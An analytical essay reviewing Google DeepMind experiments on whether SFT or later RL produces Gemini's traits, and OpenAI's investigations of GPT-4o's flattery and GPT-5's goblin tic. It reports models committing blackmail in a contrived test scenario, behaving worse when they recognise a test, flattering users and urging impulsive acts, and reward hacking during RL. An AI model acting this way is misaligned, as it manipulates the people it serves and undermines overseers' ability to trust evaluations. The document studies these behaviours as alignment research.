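The comparison estimates the combined effect of everything after SFT. It used the same base models, so it avoids the main problem with comparing two released generations. The later stages made little difference on these tests.

That is a net effect, though, so if one RL stage made Gemini refuse more and another made it refuse less, the two changes could cancel out. The result also depends on how good the SFT was. If SFT had already brought unsafe answers down to 2%, no later stage could have lowered them by more than 2 percentage points, but the same RL might have achieved much more after worse SFT. Later stages can change behaviour in other pipelines. For example, the longer RL run changed Olmo 3 32B's safety score.

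Google DeepMind doesn't extend the claim to other developers' models and warns that it may stop holding for Gemini. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the next generation is much more aware of being in a test, which is one of the measured properties. Nobody outside Google can tell whether SFT or a later stage caused the change.

The post's title names SFT alone as the cause, but its conclusion names both pretraining and SFT. One commenter asked how the pretrained models scored before SFT, which is the number needed to separate the two effects. If both the SFT-only and production models behave badly on 5% of prompts, the base model's rate could have been 60%, which would mean SFT removed most of the bad behaviour, or 5%, which would mean SFT didn't change the rate. Base models don't act as assistants and would struggle with most of these tests, so a more practical comparison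 is to train the same base model on different SFT data, as the team did in its next study.

The error bars are 95% confidence intervals that cover only the noise in the tests, not how much the scores would change if the team repeated the SFT with another seed. With two models and many measures, large seed variation would probably have made the scores stop matching on at least one measure. The team could still have missed a real change of a point or two.

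The results on user prompts may also make the models look more alike than they are, because the team used other models to flag each behaviour and says many of the flags are probably wrong. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and the later stages double the true rate of some behaviour from 0.1% to 0.2%. The flagged rate rises only from about 1.1% to 1.2%. Even with 50,000 prompts per model, that difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

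### Readers' objections

Another commenter asked what the team meant by SFT. The term could mean only training on ordinary collections of prompts and answers, or it could cover every stage in which the model learns to reproduce given text, such as the prompt distillation that Meta used for Muse Glimmer. In the broader sense, SFT could include much of Gemini's deliberate alignment training. The result would then show that this training worked by imitation, which is less surprising than safe conduct emerging from general instruction data.

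A third reader suggested that Google might be bad at safety RL. If so, the experiment shows that this particular RL did little, but it doesn't show what better RL could do. The reader compared Gemini with Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which the reader believed had some RL but little safety training. Someone else speculated in reply that Sydney had gone through SFT and no RL. As with text-davinci-002, people were drawing lessons from a model without knowing how it was trained.

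The same critic suspected that the alignment dilemmas might miss the properties that RL changes. This is plausible because the dilemmas use a single prompt, but the reward-hacking test put the models in a coding environment, where RL would probably matter. Longer tasks with more opportunities to cheat would test this objection better.

It was also unclear whether the SFT runs used exactly the same data and settings as the production models. If they didn't, the comparison changed the SFT as well as removing the later stages. A large difference is unlikely given the close match in results, because it would have had to cancel out the effect of the missing stages on test after test.

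### How a trait could survive RL

RL can improve a model's skills considerably without removing a habit that has no effect on the reward. Geodesic Research's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, published in July 2026, illustrates this with a model that chooses among three options. Let π_i be the probability of option i, r_i its reward and r̄ the average reward at the current probabilities. In each step, RL changes the option's score, from which its probability is calculated, in proportion to

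π_i · (r_i − r̄).

Suppose a model completes a coding task calmly 20% of the time, completes it while expressing distress 10% of the time, and fails 70% of the time. Success gets a reward of 1 whatever the tone, and failure gets 0, so the average reward, r̄, is 0.3. The scores change by 0.14 for calm success, 0.07 for distressed success and −0.21 for failure. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about 25%, 12% and 63%. Both kinds of success become more common, but calm success gains more because it was already more common. Geodesic, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, proves that the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded options keeps shifting towards the one that was more likely at the start.

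This shows how a habit from SFT could persist through RL that never rewards it. But it doesn't quite match what happened with Gemini. It predicts that common habits will become more common, whereas the production models showed about the same rates as the SFT-only ones. Perhaps Gemini's RL tasks seldom brought out the behaviours that the tests measured.

The toy model also suggests when the match might fail. Geodesic considers a case in which honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. If cheating is rare at the start, the model first learns to make honest attempts, but with enough RL it learns to cheat. When updates use small random samples of rollouts, runs from the same starting point can also end with different habits. In its research agenda, Geodesic argues that RL on long tasks may be the most critical source of misalignment. The group is now applying such RL to large open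 models after different kinds of midtraining and SFT, which will test how far Google DeepMind's result extends.

### Why filtering might fail

When SFT causes an unwanted behaviour, deleting the examples that display it often works poorly. After the Google DeepMind team removed expressions of negative emotion from Gemini's SFT data, the model still learned similar behaviour from the remaining examples. The team's follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, considers seven explanations.

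| Explanation | Why the trait remains |
|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses weak forms of the trait, and the model generalises from them to stronger ones |
| Subliminal learning | The answers carry the trait in seemingly unrelated text |
| Persona from pretraining | SFT data identifies the model as Gemini, and it adopts traits that pretraining text associates with Gemini |
| Persona from SFT | The remaining answers still fit an assistant with the trait |
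| Gaps in the prompts | The SFT prompts don't settle how to behave in the tested situation, so the model falls back on pretraining |
| Bad prompts | Certain prompts make the model generalise oddly, even with perfect answers |
| Fixed by pretraining | Any SFT data would produce an assistant with the trait |

The two persona explanations come from the idea that training selects an assistant character consistent with all the data. In both, as with mild examples and subliminal learning, the trait comes from the SFT answers, so having another model write the answers should remove it. If the trait came from the prompts or pretraining, changing which model writes the answers should make little difference.

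### Changing who wrote the answers

To test this, the team developed a method it calls post-training diffing. It starts with two pipelines, one that produces the trait and one that doesn't, and swaps parts between them. The team used the pipelines for Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3, which differ in their base models, SFT prompts and SFT answers.

The team started with Gemini 3 Flash's base model and 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. They trained a separate copy of the base model on each of four sets of answers to these prompts. One set was the original Olmo answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each produced one of the other sets by answering every prompt once.

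If a trait disappears with Olmo's answers but persists with Gemini's, the answers must be responsible, because the base model and prompts are the same. One sentence in the post reverses these two outcomes, but the team's definitions and results follow this logic. If the trait persists with both sets, either pretraining established it or the prompts leave a gap that pretraining fills. If it disappears with both, the prompts may be the cause, but this result would be less conclusive because a finished Gemini model's answers also differ from those in Gemini's original SFT data.

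The team tested three traits that SFT-only Gemini shows and SFT-only Olmo doesn't. To test for negative emotion, the team repeatedly told the model it was wrong and had another model rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. To test for doubt about the date, the team asked for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model questioned, in its reasoning or its answer, whether it was really 2026. To test for blackmail, the team used a modified version of a scenario from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests, and it calls the scenario highly contrived.

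| Training of the Gemini 3 Flash base model | Blackmail | Doubt about the date | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's own SFT data | Present | Present | Highest |
| Olmo prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers | Persisted | Persisted | Lower |
| Olmo prompts, Olmo's original answers | Largely gone | Largely gone | Similar to the row above |
| Olmo prompts, Kimi's or GLM's answers | Largely gone | Largely gone | Similar to the two rows above |

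Blackmail and doubt about the date therefore depended mainly on which teacher had written the SFT answers. The results with Kimi and GLM show that this wasn't limited to the Olmo data. They also fill part of the gap in the first study by showing that pretraining hadn't determined either trait in Gemini 3 Flash, since the same base model could end up with or without it depending on the SFT answers.

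Teachers that showed a trait more often tended to produce students that also showed it more often, but the students' rates differed from their teachers'. The students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and committed blackmail more often. Something in Gemini 3 Flash's base model or in the short training must have changed how strongly each trait appeared.

Doubt about the date may also be less distinctive of Gemini than the post suggests. In a quick test by a reader of Google DeepMind's post, two of Google's open Gemma models expressed only slightly more doubt about the date than a Qwen model did. A document from 2026 is somewhat unexpected for any model whose training data ends before that year. Google DeepMind's experiment still shows that the answers used in SFT affect how often a model rejects the date.

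Negative emotion fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher then made no significant difference. The team suspects the cause is something specific to Gemini's SFT prompts. They might lack examples of how to respond to repeated criticism, or Gemini might express frustration in its answers to some of them. But replacing the Gemini data with 10,000 Olmo prompts changed the prompts, the answers and the amount of data all at once. The team hasn't yet tried keeping Gemini's prompts and having Kimi or GLM answer them. If negative emotion stayed high in that test, the prompts would be the likelier cause, whereas a fall would point to Gemini's own answers.

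Pretraining seems to contribute to this trait too. After SFT on Olmo data, Olmo expressed significantly less negative emotion than the Gemini base model did.

### Mixing the two sets of answers

The team next looked for the particular answers that passed on blackmail and doubt about the date. As a baseline, it chose at random, for each prompt, whether to use Gemini's answer or Olmo's, and varied Gemini's share. If a trait simply grows in proportion to that share, f, its rate should be

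(1 − f) · Y_Olmo + f · Y_Gemini,

where Y_Olmo and Y_Gemini are the rates with all the answers from one source.

Doubt about the date increased smoothly with the share of Gemini answers in the training data. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to need fewer Gemini answers. Both traits generally increased with more Gemini data, so neither depended on a few rare examples.

The team then used another model to check the answers for the feature in question, and selected the prompts where either Gemini's answer or Olmo's had it.

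| Feature of the answer | Prompts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Refuses, on a prompt from the safety dataset WildGuardMix | 89 |
| Refuses | 210 |
| Plays a role | 540 |
| Mentions a date | 734 |
| Mentions that it might be in a simulation | 2,327 |

For most of these groups, the team trained four models. Two were trained on Gemini's answers to one part of the prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest. For the other two, the team deleted the selected prompts and took all the remaining answers from one source.

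### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The role-play prompts strongly affected blackmail, and the prompts involving dates strongly affected doubt about the date.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Absent |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |

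Replacing Gemini's answers on 5% or 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The size of the training set can't explain this, because even the larger deletion left more than 9,000 examples.

The post calls these prompts "sufficient and necessary" for the traits. They are sufficient in that training on Gemini's answers to them gave the trait to a model that otherwise learned from Olmo's answers. But Gemini's answers to them can't be necessary, because the trait remained when the team deleted those answers and kept the rest of Gemini's. Replacing them with Olmo's answers removed the trait because Olmo's answers trained the model against it.

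This becomes clearer if the effect of the replacement is split in two. Let Y_G be the trait's rate when all the answers come from Gemini, Y_D the rate after deleting the selected prompts, and Y_O the rate with Olmo's answers to those prompts. Then

Y_G − Y_O = (Y_G − Y_D) + (Y_D − Y_O).

Y_G − Y_D is how much Gemini's answers to the selected prompts contribute, given the rest of the data. Y_D − Y_O is how much adding Olmo's answers reduces the rate. If Y_G, Y_D and Y_O were 60%, 57% and 8% (invented figures), removing Gemini's answers would lower the rate by 3 points, and adding Olmo's would lower it by another 49.

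A filter tests only the first of these contributions. Deleting all 734 date prompts and seeing no improvement wouldn't show that answers about dates have no influence on the trait, because different answers to those prompts would have removed it. Methods that estimate the effect of deleting individual training examples can give the same misleading result when the remaining examples are enough to sustain the trait.

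The result suggests that replacing the bad answers a filter finds may be better than deleting them. But the new answers carry the tendencies of whichever model wrote them, so a developer who replaced Gemini's role-play answers would need to check that the resulting model could still play a role well when asked.

### What the remaining answers carry

With the date prompts deleted, the model still doubted the date if the answers to the remaining prompts came from Gemini, but not if they came from Olmo. Something in Gemini's answers to prompts that look unrelated to the date must therefore encourage this doubt, but the four runs don't show what it is.

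Subliminal learning seems unlikely to explain this. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different initial weights. That doesn't rule out hidden transfer, but the effects Tang and colleagues found between such models seem too weak to explain traits that persisted this clearly.

An explanation based on persona fits the deletion results better. Suppose the model treats each answer as evidence about which of two assistants to imitate, one that doubts the date and one that doesn't. Give each of the 734 answers about dates a weight of 0.015 and each of the other 9,266 answers a weight of 0.001, with a plus sign if Gemini wrote the answer and a minus sign if it came from Olmo's data. If S is the sum, the probability of the trait is

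1 / (1 + e^(−S)).

Deleting the date prompts and using Gemini's answers everywhere else gives an S of about 9.3, which makes the trait almost certain. Using Olmo's answers on the date prompts instead lowers S to −1.7 and the probability of the trait to 15%. Using Gemini's answers on the date prompts and Olmo's everywhere else gives an S of 1.7 and a probability of 85%. These invented weights reproduce the results of all four runs reasonably well.

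But with the same weights, random mixing would make the trait's probability jump from about 2% with 40% Gemini answers to 98% with 60%, whereas the measured doubt about the date rose smoothly. Smaller weights would smooth out the jump, but then deleting the date prompts would have a visible effect. The Google DeepMind team takes the smooth rise as mild evidence for a persona explanation. This calculation suggests that an explanation based on a choice between two fixed personas is too simple, although a model that blended several characters could behave differently.

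More ordinary generalisation could also explain the results. When the training data contains answers about dates, the student may learn directly from them, and how often it expresses doubt follows the share of those answers that Gemini wrote. When there are none, it extrapolates from the most similar answers that remain. These could be mild examples that the filter missed, such as a passing remark about an implausible claim, or answers that reflect a general habit of doubting the user's premises.

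The team says it can't yet tell whether mild examples or a persona sustains the trait. It could try ranking the remaining Gemini answers by how closely they resemble doubt about the date, then deleting more and more from the top of the list. If mild examples sustain the trait, it should fade much faster than if the team deleted the same number at random. If a persona sustains it, the two kinds of deletion should have similar effects.

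Any persona explanation also has to allow for the fact that blackmail and doubt about the date changed with the teacher, while negative emotion did not. The team argues that this makes a single underlying quality of "Gemini-ness" unlikely.

### Role-play, blackmail and Olmo's limited ability

The team thinks Gemini resorts to blackmail because it has a strong tendency to play roles and treats the scenario as one. On this view, training on Gemini's role-play answers passes on that tendency, and the blackmail with it. Other work from the laboratory supports this. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), a review of the laboratory's alignment research, reports that Gemini can behave worse when it recognises a test, because it takes the test to be about strategic ability rather than alignment.

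Role-play may not be the whole explanation. Most of the other changes to the data also affected blackmail, especially when the team added a few Gemini answers to Olmo's data. Using Gemini's answers on just the 89 WildGuardMix prompts raised the blackmail rate, even though those prompts were chosen because one of the two answers was a refusal. Apart from date mentions, no group changed doubt about the date more than expected from random mixing.

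The team suggests that many different parts of Gemini's data can pass on blackmail. Noise could also explain the result. The blackmail scores varied more in the random mixtures, and the team describes a single training run for each mixture. The team also chose WildGuardMix after an earlier experiment on each part of Olmo's data had pointed to it, and a result picked out of many is more likely to be a fluke. Repeating the WildGuardMix run with several seeds, and comparing it with runs that use Gemini's answers on 89 random prompts, would show whether so few examples have this effect.

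Olmo itself is a poor example of a model that refrains from blackmail. Its reasoning almost never showed that it had noticed the opportunity, so it may just have been too weak to see it. The rate of blackmail is approximately

P(notices the opportunity) × P(blackmails, having noticed it).

A student can have a low blackmail rate because it often misses the opportunity or because it notices and declines, and only the second reflects restraint. The team therefore measured the two separately in the Gemini students. The student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the others and was the least likely to commit blackmail once it had noticed. To illustrate with invented figures, a student that notices 90% of the time and then commits blackmail in 60% of those cases has an overall rate of 54%. If it noticed only 80% of the time, the overall rate would fall to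 48%. If it also committed blackmail in only 10% of the cases it noticed, the overall rate would fall to 8%.

So training on Olmo's answers changed what Gemini 3 Flash did with the opportunity, and lower ability explains little of the difference between students. Ability doesn't affect the test for doubt about the date in the same way, because that test only requires the model to summarise a document.

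### Following a trait back through the generations

Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers passed on two of its traits, but the answers are only the immediate cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro had gone through RL, which could have produced the traits. RL could also have indirectly affected the SFT-only models in the first study. If an earlier Gemini wrote some of their SFT answers, those answers could contain habits that the earlier model had picked up from its own RL.

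The team points out that once a developer has given a teacher a desirable behaviour, for instance by RL, it is easier to transfer that behaviour to later models. It has also tried to add good traits deliberately. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes midtraining Gemini 3 Flash on documents about how Gemini has certain traits, then fine-tuning it on synthetic conversations in which it shows them. Fine-tuning on the conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data.

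The first study produced an SFT-only version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team could now use it as a second teacher, alongside the production version, to check whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's RL is the original cause of blackmail or doubt about the date. If only the production version passed on a trait, the RL or another late stage would be the likely origin. If both versions passed it on equally, those stages would not be needed to explain it, and the team would have to look at who wrote the answers used in Gemini 3.1 Pro's own SFT.

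## GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins of GPT-5: two investigations by OpenAI

OpenAI has published two investigations of changes in its own models' behaviour. One concerned an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and the other concerned GPT-5's mentions of goblins, which became more frequent over several versions. Google DeepMind traced two of Gemini's traits by training new models on different answers, whereas OpenAI relied mostly on records it already had, such as reward scores, training data and user traffic.

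### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that went in together, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added an extra reward in RL, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It had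 also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, according to OpenAI, and the combination may have tipped the balance. A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Let q be how much more the main reward favours an honest answer than a flattering one, u how much more users' ratings favour the flattering one, and w the weight on those ratings. RL then favours flattery when

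w · u > (1 − w) · q.

Suppose w is 0.2, q is 0.1 and u is 0.3 (all invented). The left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.08, so honesty earns more reward. If better memory then makes flattery more personal and raises u to 0.5, the left side rises to 0.10 and flattery earns more. Without the ratings reward, w is 0 and the memory change does no harm. If something like this happened, removing either change would have prevented the flattery, so neither was the sole cause.

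OpenAI doesn't describe any run that removed one change and kept the others. Restoring the old version tested the update only as a whole. At the time, MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* also pointed to a system prompt change "that may have caused this" flattery. Swapping the prompts between the two versions would have tested that suspicion.

OpenAI normally tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, so it had probably already trained models that each contained one adjustment. If it kept them, it could also have scored each one for flattery. In the invented example, though, every one of them would pass, and OpenAI could detect that kind of interaction only by testing models trained with all the changes but one.

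OpenAI missed the problem in those earlier tests partly because no evaluation in its launch process specifically tracked sycophancy. The other evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users seemed to like it. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of their measures, and the new reward had trained the model to earn good ratings. A favourable result was therefore likely whether the model had become more helpful or just more flattering.

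### From one odd word to a chain of causes

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports what the company found then and over the following months.

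The table shows how strong the evidence is for each link in OpenAI's explanation. "Correlation" means two things varied together, "mechanism" means OpenAI observed a process that could produce the effect, and "intervention" means OpenAI changed something and saw the result.

| Link | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A new version used the words more | "Goblin" rose 175% and "gremlin" 52% after GPT-5.1's launch | Correlation |
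| The Nerdy personality used them most | It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of "goblin" mentions | Correlation |
| Its reward favoured them | Responses with the words scored higher in 76.2% of audited datasets | Mechanism |
| The habit spread beyond that personality | Mentions grew in nearly the same proportion without its prompt | Correlation |
| Reused outputs passed it on | GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many of the words | Mechanism, partly observed |
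| Retiring the personality reduced it | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking | Intervention on the prompt |

The first link is the weakest, because GPT-5.1 differed from its predecessor in many ways and users may also have been asking about different things. It does show that the habit was growing, and OpenAI says the habit may have started earlier.

### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, each with its own system prompt. The Nerdy one described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. Dividing each group's share of "goblin" mentions by its share of responses gives the difference in rate:

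(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

Nerdy responses thus mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as responses from the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy prompt could explain some of this difference. So could the users who chose Nerdy, since they may well talk about fantasy games more than other users do.

Comparing model versions helps to separate these explanations from training. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Goblin mentions rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and they fell under Efficient and Professional. If OpenAI didn't change the Nerdy prompt between the two versions, the prompt alone can't explain the nearly fortyfold increase under that personality.

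These figures also allow a rough estimate of the gap under GPT-5.2. If the 78-fold difference was measured on GPT-5.4, and the rest of ChatGPT's traffic changed about as much as the default personality did, the Nerdy rate under GPT-5.2 would have been only about three times the rate elsewhere (78 × 1.64 / 39.8). Most of the gap would then have arisen between the two versions, which suggests that training contributed more to it than the prompt or the users' tastes did.

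### What the reward favoured

OpenAI then used Codex, its programming tool, to search its RL records and compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other rollouts for the same task. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave a higher average score to the rollouts with those words.

OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that produces 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16. If the reward had no tendency to favour or disfavour creatures, at least 16 of 21 datasets would come out in favour about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI also picked this reward from several, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely. But it had a reason to suspect this reward before checking, because the goblins were concentrated in the personality the reward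 was for.

Comparing rollouts for the same task rules out differences between tasks, but the rollouts still differed in more than one word. The ones that mentioned goblins may have been more playful, and the playfulness may have raised the reward. OpenAI could isolate the word's effect by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun in each rollout and scoring it again.

For explaining how the habit grew, this distinction hardly matters. In a simple model of RL, each response's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If a share p of responses contains the word, that share changes at the rate

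p(1 − p) · (r_with − r_without),

where the two r's are the average rewards of responses with and without the word. A word that merely tends to appear in well-rewarded responses spreads just as fast as one the reward favours directly. While the word is rare, its rate grows by a nearly constant percentage. At 1% per step (an invented figure), it would take about 460 steps to go from one response in 10,000 to one in 100, and for most of that time hardly anyone would notice.

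The distinction matters for the remedy because, if the reward favours playful creature comparisons in general, other creatures can still appear after goblins are removed. OpenAI found several others in GPT-5.5's training data, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs, however, were legitimate.

It is also unclear who or what gave the high scores. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) describes them as rankings by human evaluators. OpenAI mentions only a reward signal, which could equally have come from a model judging how nerdy each response was.

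### How far the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit had spread, it tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without that prompt. They grew by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported without that caution that a feedback loop had spread the habit to other modes.

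We would expect equal proportional growth if RL had changed something the two conditions share. Suppose training raises the model's score for "goblin" by the same amount δ in every context. This multiplies the odds of choosing the word by e^δ, and if the word is rare, its probability grows by approximately the same factor. With δ = 1, a rate of 1 in 1,000 under the Nerdy prompt becomes 2.7 in 1,000, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 without it becomes 2.7 in 100,000.

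The figures PC Gamer took from OpenAI's chart don't fit this explanation well. If the habit had spread in proportion, mentions under the default personality should have risen about fortyfold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but they rose by 64%. These figures come from users' conversations across two releases, whereas the other measurement used samples taken during training. Other training might also have reduced goblin mentions under the default personality. OpenAI doesn't explain the mismatch. Taken at face value, the figures from users' conversations suggest that most of the growth occurred under the Nerdy prompt.

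The tracking also lacked a control. Some other reward in the same run could have encouraged creature words in ordinary conversations, and only a run without the Nerdy reward would rule that out.

A later experiment shows that this kind of spread is possible but varies. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small chat models to mention goblins under one system prompt and tested them under others. They did the same for three other behaviours, using 15 training prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. For each, they subtracted the behaviour's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. A large difference means that the behaviour appeared mainly under the training prompt.

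The habit of mentioning goblins spread widely to other prompts when it was taught under "You are a helpful assistant", but hardly spread when taught under some other prompts. The gap tended to be larger when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. Averaged over the four behaviours, the correlation between this distance and the gap was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so the effects of training spread when training alters that persona.

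They tested the idea by first training a model to respond to ordinary web text under a playful prompt as it would under the default prompt. When they then trained it to use the word "goblin", this first step reduced the gap from 61.9 points to 51.3. When they trained it to agree with users' wrong answers, the same step reduced the gap from 26.0 points to 5.6. The goblin models learned by SFT from examples that always included the word, whereas OpenAI's model learned by RL from rollouts that sometimes did. The experiment therefore makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but doesn't show how far the effects of the Nerdy reward would spread.

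Zhao and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps a chosen persona close to its original behaviour while the model trains under another prompt. In their RL experiments, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept the gains in accuracy. OpenAI could test the spread directly by repeating the Nerdy training with such a penalty on the default persona and checking whether goblins still spread to ordinary conversations.

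### When one model's outputs train the next

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet in production it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even after GPT-5.4 had lost that personality. OpenAI explains this as a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain the tic, and the tic becomes more common in rollouts. OpenAI uses rollouts as SFT data, which makes the next model more likely to produce the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI doesn't report what share of the data these examples made up, or how many came from earlier models.

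Reuse alone would normally make a habit fade more slowly, not grow. Suppose a share s of the SFT answers comes from the previous model, which uses the words at rate x, and the other answers use them at a normal rate b. A model that copies its training data faithfully will use them at the rate

(1 − s) · b + s · x.

If s is 40% and x is ten times the normal rate, the next model's rate is 4.6 times normal, and the rate of the one after that is 2.4 times normal. For the rate to rise, something has to add goblins in each generation.

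RL could do that if the reward was still in place. Selecting rollouts could do it too, because developers tend to keep the ones with the highest rewards, and the Nerdy reward gave high scores to answers that mentioned creatures. Some Nerdy rollouts may also have entered the SFT data without their system prompt. Meta did this deliberately when it trained Muse Glimmer on conversations whose system prompts it had deleted. Because the rate in Nerdy rollouts was 78 times that in other responses, replacing just 1% of the answers with Nerdy rollouts would be enough to raise the average rate by 77%. OpenAI has not published anything that shows whether this happened.

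What first caused the goblins is therefore a separate question from what caused them in GPT-5.5. The Nerdy reward in an earlier model is the best candidate for the original cause, although RL can only reinforce words that a model already produces occasionally. The immediate cause in GPT-5.5 could be recycled SFT data, the model's own RL, or both. OpenAI says it began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the source of the goblins, but it doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's RL included the Nerdy reward.

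### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This intervention removed the prompt from use but left the trained weights unchanged. Based on the traffic shares, if the people who had used Nerdy moved to other personalities and got goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would fall to about 34% of their former level (33.3 / 0.975). We would therefore expect a fall of about two thirds whether or not the reward had caused the habit.

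OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to talk about goblins, gremlins and various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to an excerpt on Slashdot, the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions and is absent from those for earlier models in the same file. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, so anyone can compare the same weights with and without it. That comparison measures how well the instruction hides the habit but doesn't show where the habit came from.

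For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. If the next models rarely mention goblins, either change could be the reason. Persistent goblin mentions would not rule out the SFT data as a cause, because Google DeepMind found that filtering out the visible examples of a trait does not always remove it. OpenAI does not appear to have published a follow-up on whether the changes worked.

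### Doubts from outside

Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, independently confirmed the trend by plotting successive GPT models' use of creature words in its own traffic. Arena said it used no instruction against gremlins, so ChatGPT's personalities and Codex's prompt can't fully explain the trend.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, the blog post that quotes Arena, is more sceptical about the cause. Its author, writing without OpenAI's explanation, ran short prompts ten times each on five GPT models. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When asked for a favourite word beginning with G and ending with N, it never chose "goblin", whereas GPT-5.2 chose it eight times. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced goblins in only two of 50 answers. The author expected an effect of RLHF to show up in such prompts, so took these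 results as evidence against one and leaned towards explaining the goblins as a weak habit that coding personas sometimes bring out.

Ten answers are too few for that conclusion. A habit would need to appear in about 26% of answers to have a 95% chance of showing up at least once in ten. OpenAI also found the tic in metaphors, which a one-word answer can't contain. The results do show that a tendency to give "goblin" as a one-word answer is a different behaviour from the tic, since GPT-5.2 showed it most and GPT-5.5, which had the worse tic in production, didn't show it at all.

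Readers of the post suggested other origins for the goblins. One pointed out that programmers' slang has long included such creatures and quoted an old Unix manual in which a gnome collects what the user types. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because it suggests why the model mentioned goblins often enough for a reward to reinforce the habit. Another reader blamed a corrupted environment in Codex that lasted 100 days in late 2025. A fault confined to Codex would not explain why two thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions came from a single personality.

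### Four training runs that would settle it

To find the immediate cause in GPT-5.5, OpenAI could retrain its base model in four ways, covering each combination of keeping or removing the Nerdy reward and keeping or filtering the creature words in the SFT data. If the filter rewrote only the phrases with irrelevant creatures, the prompts and the amount of data would stay almost the same. OpenAI would then test each version on the same set of ordinary prompts, without the Nerdy system prompt. The table shows one possible result, with invented numbers of creature mentions per 10,000 responses.

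| | Creature words filtered | Creature words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward removed | 2 | 6 |
| Nerdy reward kept | 4 | 12 |

Here the SFT data triples the rate and the reward doubles it, so both are immediate causes. The two rows would be the same if only the recycled data mattered, and the two columns would be the same if only GPT-5.5's own RL mattered. Each cause probably multiplies the rate of a rare word, so ratios are more informative than differences. A rate well above 12 in the last cell would mean that the two causes strengthen each other, because 12 is the rate expected from multiplying their separate effects.

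Distinguishing 2 mentions from 4 at two standard errors takes about 60,000 responses from each model, and generating them takes little compute compared with the training. OpenAI would also have to repeat at least some of the runs with another seed, since a verbal tic could easily vary between runs.

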